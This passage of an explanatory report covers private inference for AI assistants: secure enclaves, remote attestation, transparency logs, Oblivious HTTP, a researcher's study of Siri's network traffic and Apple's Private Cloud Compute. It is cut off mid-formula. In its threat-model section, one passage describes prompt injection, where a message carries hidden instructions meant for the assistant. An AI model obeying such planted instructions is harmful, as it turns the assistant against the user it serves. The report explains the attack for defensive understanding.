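# Private inference for AI assistants: what secure hardware and encrypted computation protect, and what they do not

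## What private inference means and whom it is meant to keep out

Private inference means running an AI model on a person's data without letting the company that operates the model read that data. "Inference" means using a finished model, as opposed to training one. Apple introduced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google with Private AI Compute late that year. These services rely on processors that can isolate a running program from the machine's owners. A smaller group of methods relies on encryption alone and so far runs much more slowly.

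The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), describes the goal of private inference as replacing "I promise not to look" with "I can't." How close a system comes to that goal depends on who is trying to look, and several parties may be able to see an ordinary request to an assistant.

### An ordinary request

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a long message from a doctor. The phone encrypts the request before sending it, so a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network sees only scrambled bytes. But the provider's server decrypts the request to run the model, and encryption in transit doesn't protect it during that step. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains why the server must decrypt it. A neural network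 is a long series of arithmetic operations, which need the actual values of the input and of the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

The server's ordinary processor (CPU) first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. It then passes the numbers to a graphics processor (GPU), which does the heavy arithmetic. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) concludes that protecting the GPU alone would leave the prompt exposed, since the CPU handles the readable text.

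The model then works in two stages. First it reads the prompt, processing all the tokens together. In each of its layers, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a "key" and a "value". Then it generates the answer one token at a time, using the keys and values of all earlier tokens to produce each new one. The server keeps these keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. In Llama 3 8B, an openly released model from Meta, each token adds a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of 8 attention heads in each of 32 layers. That makes 2 × 128 × 8 × 32 = 65,536 numbers, or about 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. A conversation of 2,000 tokens therefore leaves about 260 megabytes on the server.

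A private system has to guard the KV cache as closely as the prompt, because the server computes the cache directly from the prompt, even though nobody can read it like a page of text. Keeping the cache between requests saves time when the user asks a follow-up question, but it also means that data derived from the conversation remains after each request. Meta chose to give up this time saving. According to its technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised in October 2026), the server discards the cache after each request, and the phone resends the conversation history each time.

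### Who might be looking

A network observer is anyone who carries or taps the traffic, such as the owner of a Wi-Fi network or an internet provider. Ordinary encryption hides the content of messages from this observer, but not their timing or size. Timing and size are side channels, which means they can reveal information about a message without exposing its content.

Private inference is meant chiefly to keep out the provider, the company that runs the assistant. Cryptographers distinguish an honest-but-curious provider, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees, from one that would alter its software to see more. A design that stops only the first kind is much easier to build than one that stops both. Green thinks current systems probably do keep the provider out, and worries more about everyone else an assistant deals with.

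A rogue employee or an intruder with an administrator's stolen password can use the provider's access without the provider's consent. Meta lists malicious or compromised insiders first among the attackers it considers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and assume an attacker who completely controls every machine and network outside the sealed area.

Private inference is also meant to keep out the cloud host, because many providers rent their machines. The company that owns the model, the company that owns the computers and the person who owns the data may then all distrust one another. The same hardware that hides a prompt from the host can also protect the model's owner by hiding the model's weights, which are expensive to produce and worth stealing.

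Someone with physical access, such as a technician in the data centre or a person who handles the server on its way there, can attach equipment to the memory or the wiring. The documents differ on whether the protection covers such attacks. Meta quotes a general definition of sealed hardware from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which includes anyone with physical access among those the hardware should keep out. But *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its protected GPUs defend against, and adds that researchers in 2025 broke leading products with less than $1,000 of equipment.

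The chip maker is in an even stronger position, because the phone's trust in a server ultimately depends on keys the chip maker controls. Meta's white paper places collusion with its hardware vendors out of scope. This exclusion is common but significant, because the user has no technical protection against a chip maker that colludes.

A government can demand data that a company holds, or demand that the company change its system to retain more. If the company deletes all user data after answering each user's request, it has none to hand over under the first kind of demand, but the second is harder to guard against. Green mentions Britain's Technical Capability Notices, which let the government require a provider to alter a service, possibly for users in other countries too.

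Finally, other users may share a server with the victim. Meta warns that a break-in at one of its sealed machines could expose messages from several people, since each machine serves many. Another user can also send the victim a message with hidden instructions, hoping the assistant will read and obey them. This is called prompt injection, and sealing the server does not prevent it.

### Four grounds for a privacy claim

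A company that says "your data stays private" may mean any of four quite different things.

Private inference may mean that the model runs on the user's own device. The prompt then never leaves it, and the user has to trust only its maker and the software on it. This limits how capable the model can be. Sun and Guzzo (2026), two TikTok employees, note in their talk *Private AI* that the most powerful models run on server-class hardware. A phone that can summarise a text message may not be able to work through a year of email.

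Private inference may mean a written policy. The provider receives the prompt in readable form and promises to limit who sees it, how long it is kept and what the company does with it. The user has to trust the company's honesty, its control over its staff, its defences against intruders and its ability to resist legal demands. A court can force even a sincere provider to hand over data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI was compelled to produce 20 million user chats, which the court could demand because OpenAI had stored them. OpenAI objected to the order and wrote that its long-term plans included encryption that would make private conversations inaccessible even to the company.

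Private inference may mean using attested hardware, where the server seals the program off from the server's owner and proves to the user's phone which program it is running. Instead of trusting the provider's conduct, the user trusts the chip maker, the physical security of the building and whoever inspects the software. Everything that must behave correctly is usually called the trusted computing base. In these systems it is large, and includes processors, firmware, an operating system and the program that runs the model. In a passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, the Confidential Computing Consortium says the goal is to make breaking in "not an economically or logically viable attack". This is a claim about the cost of an attack, which is much weaker than a claim that the provider can't read the user's data.

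Private inference may also mean that a cryptographic proof shows the server cannot learn the input, however its owner behaves. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data it cannot decrypt, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet scalable or fast enough for AI inference. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without seeing one another's inputs, but this protection fails if too many of them collude. With both methods, the user trusts the mathematics, the assumptions behind it and the people who implemented it.

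### How a phone can check a distant server

The large deployed services rely on the third of these grounds, attested hardware. Attested hardware needs four parts, each of which closes a gap the others leave open.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code and its data from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. In Meta's system, the TEE holds a whole virtual machine, a software computer with its own operating system. This is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), and AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are two technologies for building one. The host, meaning the physical machine and its controlling software, starts the CVM and carries its traffic, but the system is designed as if the host were hostile. The processor encrypts the CVM's memory with keys that the host never receives. It also disables the debugging tools that would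 let an administrator pause a program and inspect it.

Isolation alone would protect a program that spies on users as well as one that does not, so the phone needs a way to check which software is inside. In a process called measurement, the hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads as the machine starts. This fingerprint is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how this works in stages: permanent firmware measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the core of the operating system, and so on. Each stage measures the next before starting it, so normally no program has to supply its own measurement.

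The phone still needs to verify the fingerprint, because it receives it through the company it is trying to check. Remote attestation makes this possible. Each chip uses a secret attestation key to sign a report of the fingerprint, and WhatsApp's app carries AMD's root key, which it uses to verify the signature. The signed report also includes a random number that the phone has just chosen, which shows that the report is fresh, and information that ties the report to an encryption key the CVM has created inside itself. If the phone encrypts its request so that only the holder of that key can open it, the host can pass the request along but cannot read it.

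Someone must still decide which fingerprints are acceptable. A provider could write a spying version, have the chip measure it correctly and present it to the phone as the latest release. A transparency log prevents this, or at least makes it risky. It is a public, append-only record in which the provider must enter the fingerprint of every version it may run. The log's operator returns a signed receipt, which the server has to show to the phone. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, acknowledges that a log does not stop a dishonest publisher but makes it answerable afterwards. Even that depends on everyone seeing the same log. If its operator could show one history to the victim and another to the auditors, a spying version would go undetected.

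In the example of the message from the doctor, suppose the provider has logged its current server software under the fingerprint 7c1e (real ones are much longer). An employee then adds a line that copies every prompt to a disk, which changes the software's fingerprint to b940. The chip, working correctly, signs a report containing b940. The phone confirms that the signature is valid and the random number is correct, but it finds no log receipt for b940. It therefore closes the connection without sending the message, which engineers call failing closed.

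The employee could try other attacks, and the design guards against most of them. An old report for 7c1e would contain the wrong random number. An expiry date or a list of revoked versions would block an earlier version with a known weakness. If the employee added b940 to the public log, the phone would accept it, but the entry would stay there for outside researchers to find. But an attacker who steals an attestation key from a chip can sign any report, which is why so much of the research on breaking these systems targets those keys.

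Even when every check passes, it shows the phone's user only that the server runs a particular published program. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues write of systems in a good state "(for some value of 'good')", and somebody still has to read the program and judge whether it is good. Reviewers read source code, but the fingerprint belongs to the finished binary file, which people cannot easily read. The cleanest way to connect the two is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file and therefore the same fingerprint. If a provider does not offer that, reviewers must examine the binary itself or take the provider's word that it matches the source.

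The GPU needs a similar check. In Meta's system, the CVM requests a signed report from the Nvidia GPU, compares it with reference values from Nvidia, and shuts down if they differ. Data then travels encrypted between the CPU and GPU. It is unencrypted in the GPU's memory, a weakness that Meta acknowledges and that is useful mainly to an attacker with physical access.

### Hiding who is asking

All of this protects what the user wrote, but the server can still see where the request came from, because each internet connection carries a network address. Over time, a provider could learn that one household uses an assistant every night at three without reading any of the messages.

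*Oblivious HTTP*, by Thomson and Wood, specifies a way to separate a phone's address from its request. The phone encrypts the request for a server called the gateway but sends it to a different server, the relay. The relay receives the phone's address but cannot decrypt the request. It forwards the request under its own address, so the gateway can decrypt the request without learning which phone sent it. Different organisations must run the two servers, because a single owner, or two owners who shared their records, could match requests to addresses. WhatsApp uses a relay run by Fastly, an American network company, and a gateway run by Meta.

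A provider also wants to keep out strangers and limit heavy use, but an ordinary login would identify the user, which the relay is meant to prevent. Anonymous credentials let the phone prove that it belongs to a valid user without showing which one. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes a version in which the phone first proves to an attester that its user is valid, and the attester may well know who that user is. An issuer, relying on the attester's check, then grants a credential that the phone can later use once, and the mathematics prevents anyone from matching the used credential to the occasion when it was granted. (Davidson and colleagues call this credential a "token", but it is unrelated to the tokens a language model reads.) They warn that the network address can still identify the user, so the credential needs to be combined with something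 like the relay.

Hiding a user's identity is a separate protection from hiding the content of a request. Oblivious HTTP on its own hides the user's network address from the gateway, but the gateway can still read the request. If that request contains the doctor's letter, with the patient's name at the top, removing the address achieves very little. Thomson and Wood caution that a server can link requests through their content. A sealed server that never reveals the content of requests may still leave a record of who used it and when.

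Private inference services combine the two by putting one layer of encryption inside another. In Meta's version, the gateway removes the outer layer, checks the anonymous credential and chooses a CVM without information identifying the sender. The inner layer stays in place until the request reaches that CVM. This provides non-targetability, meaning that an attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the whole system. Someone who has secretly broken into one server cannot direct a chosen victim's messages to it, although people whose requests happen to go there are still exposed.

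## Siri's network traffic in 2025: what a voice assistant sent, and to which servers

These checks protect a request only if the device sends it to a sealed server. An assistant can also use its maker's ordinary servers, and the user may see the same screen either way. In 2025 Yoav Magid, a researcher at the Israeli company Lumia Security, examined the traffic leaving a Mac to learn where Siri, Apple's voice assistant, sent users' requests.

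Private Cloud Compute, Apple's sealed service, handled the heavier tasks of Apple Intelligence, the company's newer AI features. Siri also had its own older servers for dictation and search. In *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025) found that when a user dictated a message to Siri, the Mac sent the text to one of these older servers, not to Private Cloud Compute. He presented the work that August at the Black Hat USA security conference in Las Vegas.

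### What left the Mac

Magid used a Mac running macOS Sequoia with Apple Intelligence turned on. He passed its traffic through a program that could decrypt it on the way out, so he saw roughly what Apple's servers would receive. Some of Siri's connections accept only one particular security certificate, which normally prevents this kind of inspection, so he disabled that check on his own machine. The method shows what a device sends, but not whether anyone at Apple stores or reads the data, or what else Apple does with it. The results may also not apply exactly to an iPhone.

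Magid began with simple prompts. "Hello" and a question about the time produced no traffic. "What is the weather today?" produced two packets, one for the dictation server and one for the search server. The search packet contained coordinates precise enough to identify the café where he was working. A forecast needs a location, and Apple's Siri policy discloses that Apple collects it and that users can turn this off. But Magid reports that once a user has agreed, Siri attaches the location to every request, even when the request doesn't need it.

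The same packet listed the weather apps on the Mac, including one inside a Windows virtual machine he had installed. When he asked about email instead, he found a list of his email programs. Siri also sent details of whatever audio the Mac was playing. He was surprised to find that these included the title of a confidential document from Notion, a note-taking app.

Next he asked Siri to send "Good morning" to a contact on WhatsApp. The Mac sent the dictation server the text of the message, the recipient's phone number and other identifiers. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them, but this did not protect the copy sent to Apple, because Siri received the text before WhatsApp encrypted it. Turning off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp did not stop the Mac from sending this data. Messages typed directly into WhatsApp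 were unaffected.

Magid then blocked Siri's connection to Apple's servers and tried again. The WhatsApp message still went out, so the Mac had evidently determined the app, the recipient and the text locally. He advises companies to block the dictation server at their firewalls, which he says should not hinder Siri, whereas blocking the search server does impair it. Delivering the message did not require the extra copy, though Apple may have had some use for it that he could not observe, such as improving speech recognition.

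Magid, in the slides for *AppleStorm*, sorts the traffic by feature and destination:

| Feature | Where the Mac sent data | What it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Siri's dictation server | Names of open apps, details of audio playing, contents of dictated messages |
| Siri | Siri's search server | Names of installed apps related to the question, location, details of audio playing |
| Writing Tools (rewriting and proofreading) | Private Cloud Compute | Data relevant to the task |
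| ChatGPT, reached through Apple's features | Apple's relay to ChatGPT and, for some requests, Siri's search server | The prompt; sign-in data to the relay only |
| Image Playground (image generation) | No server recorded | None recorded |

He also classifies each Siri task by where it was processed. Messages, email and calendar entries count as on-device tasks, but for all three the Mac sent the dictation server data on which apps were open and what was playing. A company can therefore truthfully say that a task runs on the device even when data about it leaves the device.

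### Apple's reply

Magid reported his findings to Apple in February 2025. In March, after he supplied logs and pictures, Apple acknowledged the issue and told him it would work towards a fix. In July, however, Apple said that the issue came from the way third-party services such as WhatsApp used SiriKit, Apple's toolkit for connecting outside apps to Siri, and that it was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence. Apple added that Siri's servers were not part of Private Cloud Compute.

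To check the explanation, Magid sent a message through iMessage, Apple's own app, and saw the same behaviour. He then built a small messaging app by following Apple's documentation, and Siri sent Apple the text of that app's messages too. Misuse by WhatsApp therefore can't explain what he saw. Apple may have meant that SiriKit works this way by design, which is how the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, understood the reply.

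CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence's data handling* (2025) reports that after Magid's talk, Apple told a reporter it "respectfully disagrees" with the research and pointed to SiriKit and Siri's privacy policies. One sentence in the article says the dictated messages passed through Private Cloud Compute, but Magid found that they did not. Apple's *SiriKit security for iOS, iPadOS, and watchOS* explains how Siri limits what it gives to an outside app. For example, a payment app without access to the user's contacts receives the words "my mother" but not her name. The document does not mention that Apple itself may receive a copy of a message.

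### A broken promise or an invisible boundary

In *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri*, published in January 2025, Apple said it neither stores a user's data nor has access to it "when Siri uses Private Cloud Compute". Magid's findings don't contradict this, because the dictated messages never reached Private Cloud Compute. Magid has a stronger case on another promise in the same statement, that when Siri does need a server, it uses "as little data as possible to deliver an accurate result". That promise is hard to reconcile with sending Apple the full text of a message that Siri could deliver with the server blocked.

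Magid's broader complaint is that users could not tell which of Apple's two privacy policies applied to them, the one for Siri or the one for Apple Intelligence. If a user asked Siri for the weather, the question went to Siri's servers under the Siri policy, but if the user told Siri to ask ChatGPT, it went through Apple Intelligence under the other policy. Magid describes this second route as Private Cloud Compute, although he elsewhere lists the ChatGPT relay as a separate service, so even a specialist reading the traffic had some trouble telling the services apart. Apple had also advertised the new Siri as drawing on Apple Intelligence, so a customer could reasonably have assumed that Siri used Private Cloud Compute. EFF, reviewing the documentation before Apple rebuilt Siri in 2026, concluded that Siri had nothing like Private Cloud Compute and that it was too hard for users to find out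 where their data went.

Remote attestation can't ensure that a request goes to the private system, because the phone's software chooses the route before any check begins. To protect an assistant's user, someone has to establish which requests the private system covers, and in 2025 that required a researcher who could decrypt his own machine's traffic.

### Assistants protected only by policy

Only the company's policy protects a request that goes to an ordinary server, and the makers of all three large voice assistants have faced legal action over how they handled recordings.

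Apple once had human reviewers grade Siri recordings. According to the statement reproduced in Apple World Today's *Apple issues statement about Siri's privacy protections*, it suspended the programme in 2019 and promised to stop keeping audio by default, but would continue using computer-generated transcripts. Users sued, alleging that Siri had recorded private conversations, and in December 2024 Apple agreed to pay $95 million, a figure reported by PYMNTS and by Reuters via LexisNexis. Apple said it settled to avoid further litigation, according to MacRumors' *Apple Highlights Privacy Commitment After Settling Siri Spying Lawsuit* (2025). The January statement about Private Cloud Compute came out within days of that explanation.

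Google agreed to a similar settlement of $68 million in January 2026, subject to a judge's approval. Users complained about "false accepts", in which Google Assistant mistakes ordinary speech for its wake words and starts recording. They said Google used these recordings to target advertising, which Google denied. The settlement would also cover people whose recordings Google disclosed to an outside review company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Agrees to Pay $68 Million Over Device Recordings Suit* (2026). Neither settlement establishes that the allegations were true.

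In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon had repeatedly assured users of its Alexa assistant that they could delete their voice recordings and location data, then kept some of the data for years and used it to improve Alexa. The FTC also alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. According to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, and a federal court entered an order that forbids it to misrepresent how it keeps and deletes such data. Amazon responded that it had discussed its approach to children's privacy with the FTC before launching the children's service, and that parents could easily delete recordings and transcripts. Users had no way to check from outside the company whether Amazon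 had deleted a recording.

Owners of three Echo models (the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15) could once have the audio of their commands processed on the device, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Amazon ended the option on 28 March 2025 and confirmed that it would process all Echo recordings in its own data centres, according to Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*. In an email quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, Amazon told affected customers that new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". It moved them to a setting under which it receives each recording and deletes it after processing. They also lost voice ID, which recognises who is speaking. These customers now had to trust Amazon to delete audio that it had previously never received. Two years earlier,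 the FTC had accused the company of failing to delete recordings.

### Where requests go in 2026

Since Magid's findings, Apple has changed where much of Siri runs. In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant whose models run on the device and on Private Cloud Compute. It reached users in September. In *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, Klosowski (2026) notes that users get a more useful assistant in exchange for giving it deeper access to what is on the phone.

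Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, sets out the current rules. If the user turns on Siri AI, the device may process a request itself or send it to Private Cloud Compute. If Siri AI is off or unsupported, Siri never uses Private Cloud Compute. It processes requests on the device "whenever possible" and otherwise sends what the user says to Apple's servers. Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones older than the 15 Pro and, at launch, to iPhone and iPad users in the European Union. Apple also warns that a Watch or HomePod may need extra server processing of audio and transcripts.

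Even with Siri AI on, some requests leave Private Cloud Compute. Suppose a user asks Siri about the side effects of a drug mentioned in the doctor's message. Private Cloud Compute analyses the question, and if its analysis shows that a web search is needed, Apple may receive and store the request "or a subset of it", under the terms in Apple's *Search & Privacy*. Apple stores such queries by default to improve its search service, though users can turn this off. It labels them with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the user's account. This makes it harder to build a profile from one person's queries, but Apple can still read each query.

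Apple keeps audio only from users who opt in to help improve Siri. It may store their recordings and transcripts for up to two years, and longer for the small share that its staff review, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*. With iOS 27, Apple began asking users to let it train on their Siri data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026). The new Siri app also keeps a conversation history, which Apple syncs between a user's devices with end-to-end encryption. Users can set the app to delete conversations after 30 days or a year, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*.

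Users can now see part of the routing. Apple's separate Apple Intelligence policy describes a report users can turn on that lists the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute and to extensions such as ChatGPT. Apple mentions no similar list for queries sent to its search service. Some AI features now run on Google's servers, and Apple added a pop-up for these in July, as Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*.

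Apple does not say in these policies whether the text of a dictated WhatsApp message still reaches the old dictation server, or how Siri chooses the "subset" of a request that goes to search. Repeating Magid's experiment on the new software could answer the first question. When Apple announced Siri AI in June, no independent researchers had tested it in ordinary use, according to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

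Amazon relies on its cloud for Alexa+, the generative version of its assistant. Mynavi News (2025) quotes, in Japanese, an Amazon statement that describes two protections: a privacy dashboard, where users find their interactions and settings, and the secure infrastructure of Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. The dashboard gives users some control over what Amazon keeps, and the secure infrastructure helps keep intruders out, but neither prevents Amazon from reading a request.

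## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Apple's own servers

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that even its own administrators could not read a request while a server was working on it. The promise covers only requests that reach the system, and the dictated messages Magid followed never did. Apple makes the phones, the servers' chips and the software on both, so a user of the original system depends on one company for nearly everything. (A newer version, which Apple announced in 2026, runs on Google's cloud.)

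Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the design in June 2024, begins with the ways an ordinary cloud service can leak data by accident, even if the company sincerely forbids it. A new software release may log more than the last one. Engineers investigating a fault may record thousands of requests at the machine that distributes traffic, and an administrator backing up a failing server may copy users' data.

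### The five requirements

One of the five requirements Apple set itself is stateless computation. A server, which Apple calls a node, must use a person's data only to answer the request and keep nothing afterwards. The program that runs the model deletes the data when it finishes, and the node periodically recycles the memory areas that held it, in case anything remains. The node encrypts whatever it writes to its data disk with a key that the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, picks at random at each restart and never saves. Restarting the node therefore makes the disk's old contents unreadable.

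Between restarts, though, deletion depends on software. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget what it has seen. Apple's second requirement, enforceable guarantees, addresses this with technical limits instead of rules for staff. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can add to the approved list while the node is running. The machines that only pass requests along have no keys to decrypt them, so their logs can't expose a prompt.

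The third requirement, no privileged runtime access, rules out tools that administrators normally use. A node has no remote shell (the command line through which engineers log in to a distant server), no debugger and no general logging system. Only measurements that Apple has specified in advance may leave it. Mortensen (2025) explains in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* that the login program is removed because a rule against logging in would still leave a way in. Mortensen, whose company sells a similar service, adds that engineers therefore have far less to work with when they diagnose a failure.

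For the fourth requirement, non-targetability, Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat some of a node's hardware protections and extract the data it is processing. Apple tries to make such an attack expensive to repeat on many machines and useless for targeting a particular person. This is more than Nvidia takes on with its protected GPUs, but Apple does not claim that the attack is impossible. Apple photographs each node's components at high resolution during manufacture, fits a tamper switch and inspects the node again at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. It also hides users' identities from the machines that choose nodes, so that an attacker can't steer one person's requests to a compromised node.

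The last requirement, verifiable transparency, is that outside researchers can examine the software and confirm that Apple runs the same software in production. For this, Apple relies on the attestation and transparency log described earlier, and it logs every production release.

### One request, there and back

Dittmar and colleagues took apart the client software on Macs and an iPhone. They found that on macOS 15.4, a request to summarise the message from the doctor would go to Private Cloud Compute, while proofreading and rewriting stayed on the device. Magid had listed all of these Writing Tools under Private Cloud Compute. A background program routes each request without notifying the user, and Dittmar and colleagues found no setting that would keep everything local.

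The device has to get permission to use the service without letting Apple recognise it later. It first identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service and receives a long-lived credential issued for that user and device. The credential is anonymous, so Apple can't match it to the user when the device uses it later. The device then presents it to a second Apple service, through an Oblivious HTTP relay that hides the device's network address, and receives a batch of anonymous, single-use credentials.

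When the user asks for the summary, the device requests nodes, again through the relay. Apple's load balancer, the machine that distributes work, returns a small set of nodes that are likely to be free. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation and looks for the node's software in the log. It encrypts the doctor's message with a request key, then encrypts that key separately for each node that passed.

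The package travels through the relay, which Mortensen identifies as Cloudflare, an American network company. Apple's gateway receives a single-use credential and some information about which model the request needs, but not the address. It checks the credential and forwards the request to a node. The node uses its private key to recover the request key and decrypts the message. It also checks the long-lived credential, which the device encrypted along with the message. It then runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the message.

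The main keys in this exchange are as follows:

| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Request key | The user's device, and any chosen node that decrypts it | Encrypts the request |
| Node's private key | That node's Secure Enclave, which is built never to release it | Recovers the request key |
| Disk key | That node's Secure Enclave, until the next restart | Encrypts what the node writes to its data disk |
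| Credential-signing keys | Apple's two credential services | Show that a device may use the service |
| Software-signing key | Apple | Authorises code to run on a node |
| Key that certifies nodes | Apple | Vouches that a node is genuine |

Apple can't use its signing keys to open a request that a device has encrypted for an honest node, but it could use them to make a dishonest node look acceptable. If Apple signed spying software in the ordinary way, the software's fingerprint would have to appear in the log. But this safeguard depends on the chip reporting the fingerprint correctly, and Apple designs the chip and certifies its keys. Mortensen says the attestation would be undermined if, for example, the keys were generated badly at the factory or set to the same trivial value on every machine, though he does not accuse Apple of either.

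### The odds that a compromised node can read a request

Some invented numbers show how much protection non-targetability gives. Imagine 1,000 nodes, of which an attacker secretly controls 5, and a device that encrypts its request for 10 nodes chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 10 is compromised is

1 − (995/1000 × 994/999 × … × 986/991) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percent. In those cases the attacker holds a key that could open the request. But only one of the 10 nodes needs to process it, and if the load balancer picks that node fairly, the chance that the request actually lands on a compromised one is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5 percent.

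The attacker also does not choose whose requests reach a compromised node. Someone who wants to read the doctor's message to one particular patient has to wait for it to arrive there by chance. If a person sends 100 requests while the compromise goes unnoticed, the chance that at least one lands on a compromised node is about 39 percent. Non-targetability is therefore good protection for someone an attacker has singled out, such as a politician or a journalist, and weaker protection against an attacker who is content to read whatever comes in.

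An attacker who controlled the load balancer as well as some nodes could offer devices those compromised nodes far more often. The attacker still would not know which device belonged to the intended victim, because the relay hides the device's IP address. Apple says an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer requests by address. An attacker could divert everyone's traffic without knowing any addresses, but this would distort the pattern of node selection. Apple says it made that pattern open to statistical auditing for this reason.

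### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release so that researchers could compare it with the fingerprint in the log. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the node software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can start a release, send requests to demonstration models, and modify or debug the software. The environment includes a virtual Secure Enclave, which Apple had not offered to researchers before. Apple also released the source code of some components, including the one that creates and checks attestations, under a limited-use licence.

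In 2024 Apple's bounty programme offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that ran arbitrary code with any permissions the attacker wanted, and up to $250,000 for one that obtained a user's request data outside the protected nodes. The maximum for obtaining such data from a privileged position on the network was $150,000. Apple also publishes outside examination reports on the service, and says the latest covers the period to 30 April 2026. Readers can't reproduce the examiner's conclusion about Apple's controls themselves, whereas they can inspect a software image.

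The published software is hard to study. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple does not offer reproducible builds, so reviewers have to work from machine code, and that the compiled files lack the names that would help reviewers follow the code. Reviewers also can't use the virtual machine to check whether the physical chip behaves as Apple describes.

The production model is mostly closed as well. Apple offered no general chat window or programming interface for it, so Dittmar and colleagues had to turn off important security protections on their test Macs to ask it their own questions. They could then measure its accuracy and biases. Attestation covers neither, so a correctly identified model can still summarize the doctor's message badly.

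People outside Apple also cannot rule out that it might one day sign a malicious release. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that Apple's log makes it harder to replace a release secretly. However, Apple allowed itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. During that time, devices would accept the release, and researchers might have only its fingerprint. A malicious release could therefore read users' messages before anyone used the log to discover it.

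### The Trail of Bits critique

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the design within days of the announcement. Its review, *PCC*, calls the design excellent as conventional security and better than many existing cloud designs. The reviewers had only Apple's post and no code, and several of their doubts were about what Apple would later release.

Their most basic objection was that attestation gives users limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple's October 2024 release did not change that. The research tools let outsiders study how a node creates an attestation, and the examination reports add another organisation's judgement to Apple's, but users still have to trust Apple, which certifies the nodes.

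Trail of Bits also worried about Apple's graphics processors, which had seen much less use in AI than Nvidia's. Earlier in 2024 it had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a shared GPU's memory, including a language model's answers. Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable when the review appeared. An attacker would need to run code on the same node as the victim, which Apple's code signing is meant to prevent. Trail of Bits also thought non-targetability would make a chosen victim hard to reach. These protections make the risk smaller than on a shared computer, but the flaw shows why outsiders would like to examine the chip itself.

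Trail of Bits also wanted Apple to commit explicitly to not training on users' requests in the future. A model retains traces of what it learns from, so a system that trained on those requests could not be stateless. Apple's post already said that devices send data for the "sole, exclusive purpose" of answering the request, which rules out training if Apple keeps to it. Inspecting each release can show whether that release lets a node save requests, but inspection doesn't restrict what Apple releases later.

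Trail of Bits had said that nobody could judge the restrictions on logging without knowing which fields a node was allowed to send out. Apple responded in October 2024 by releasing the source code of the program that filters those logs. Apple's claim that outsiders could detect unfair node selection by studying statistics is open to doubt. Trail of Bits argued that an attacker who controlled both a node and the load balancer could fake the statistics, unless auditors measured traffic on the network itself.

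### What researchers found in 2026

Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices used the published protocol, but that Apple's servers skipped some credential checks. The researchers could use a "single-use" credential between two and five times before it stopped working. They could also move credentials from one Mac to another and mix the two sets, although a node was supposed to check whether a single-use credential came from the accompanying long-lived one, according to Apple's documentation. When they erased the signature on a long-lived credential, the node still accepted it, even though the published source code contained a check for this.

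These failures mostly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how much. None of them let the researchers read another person's request. A different finding bears more directly on anonymity. In the standard scheme, each single-use credential contains a random number. In Apple's version, that number has to equal

SHA-256(long-lived credential ‖ salt),

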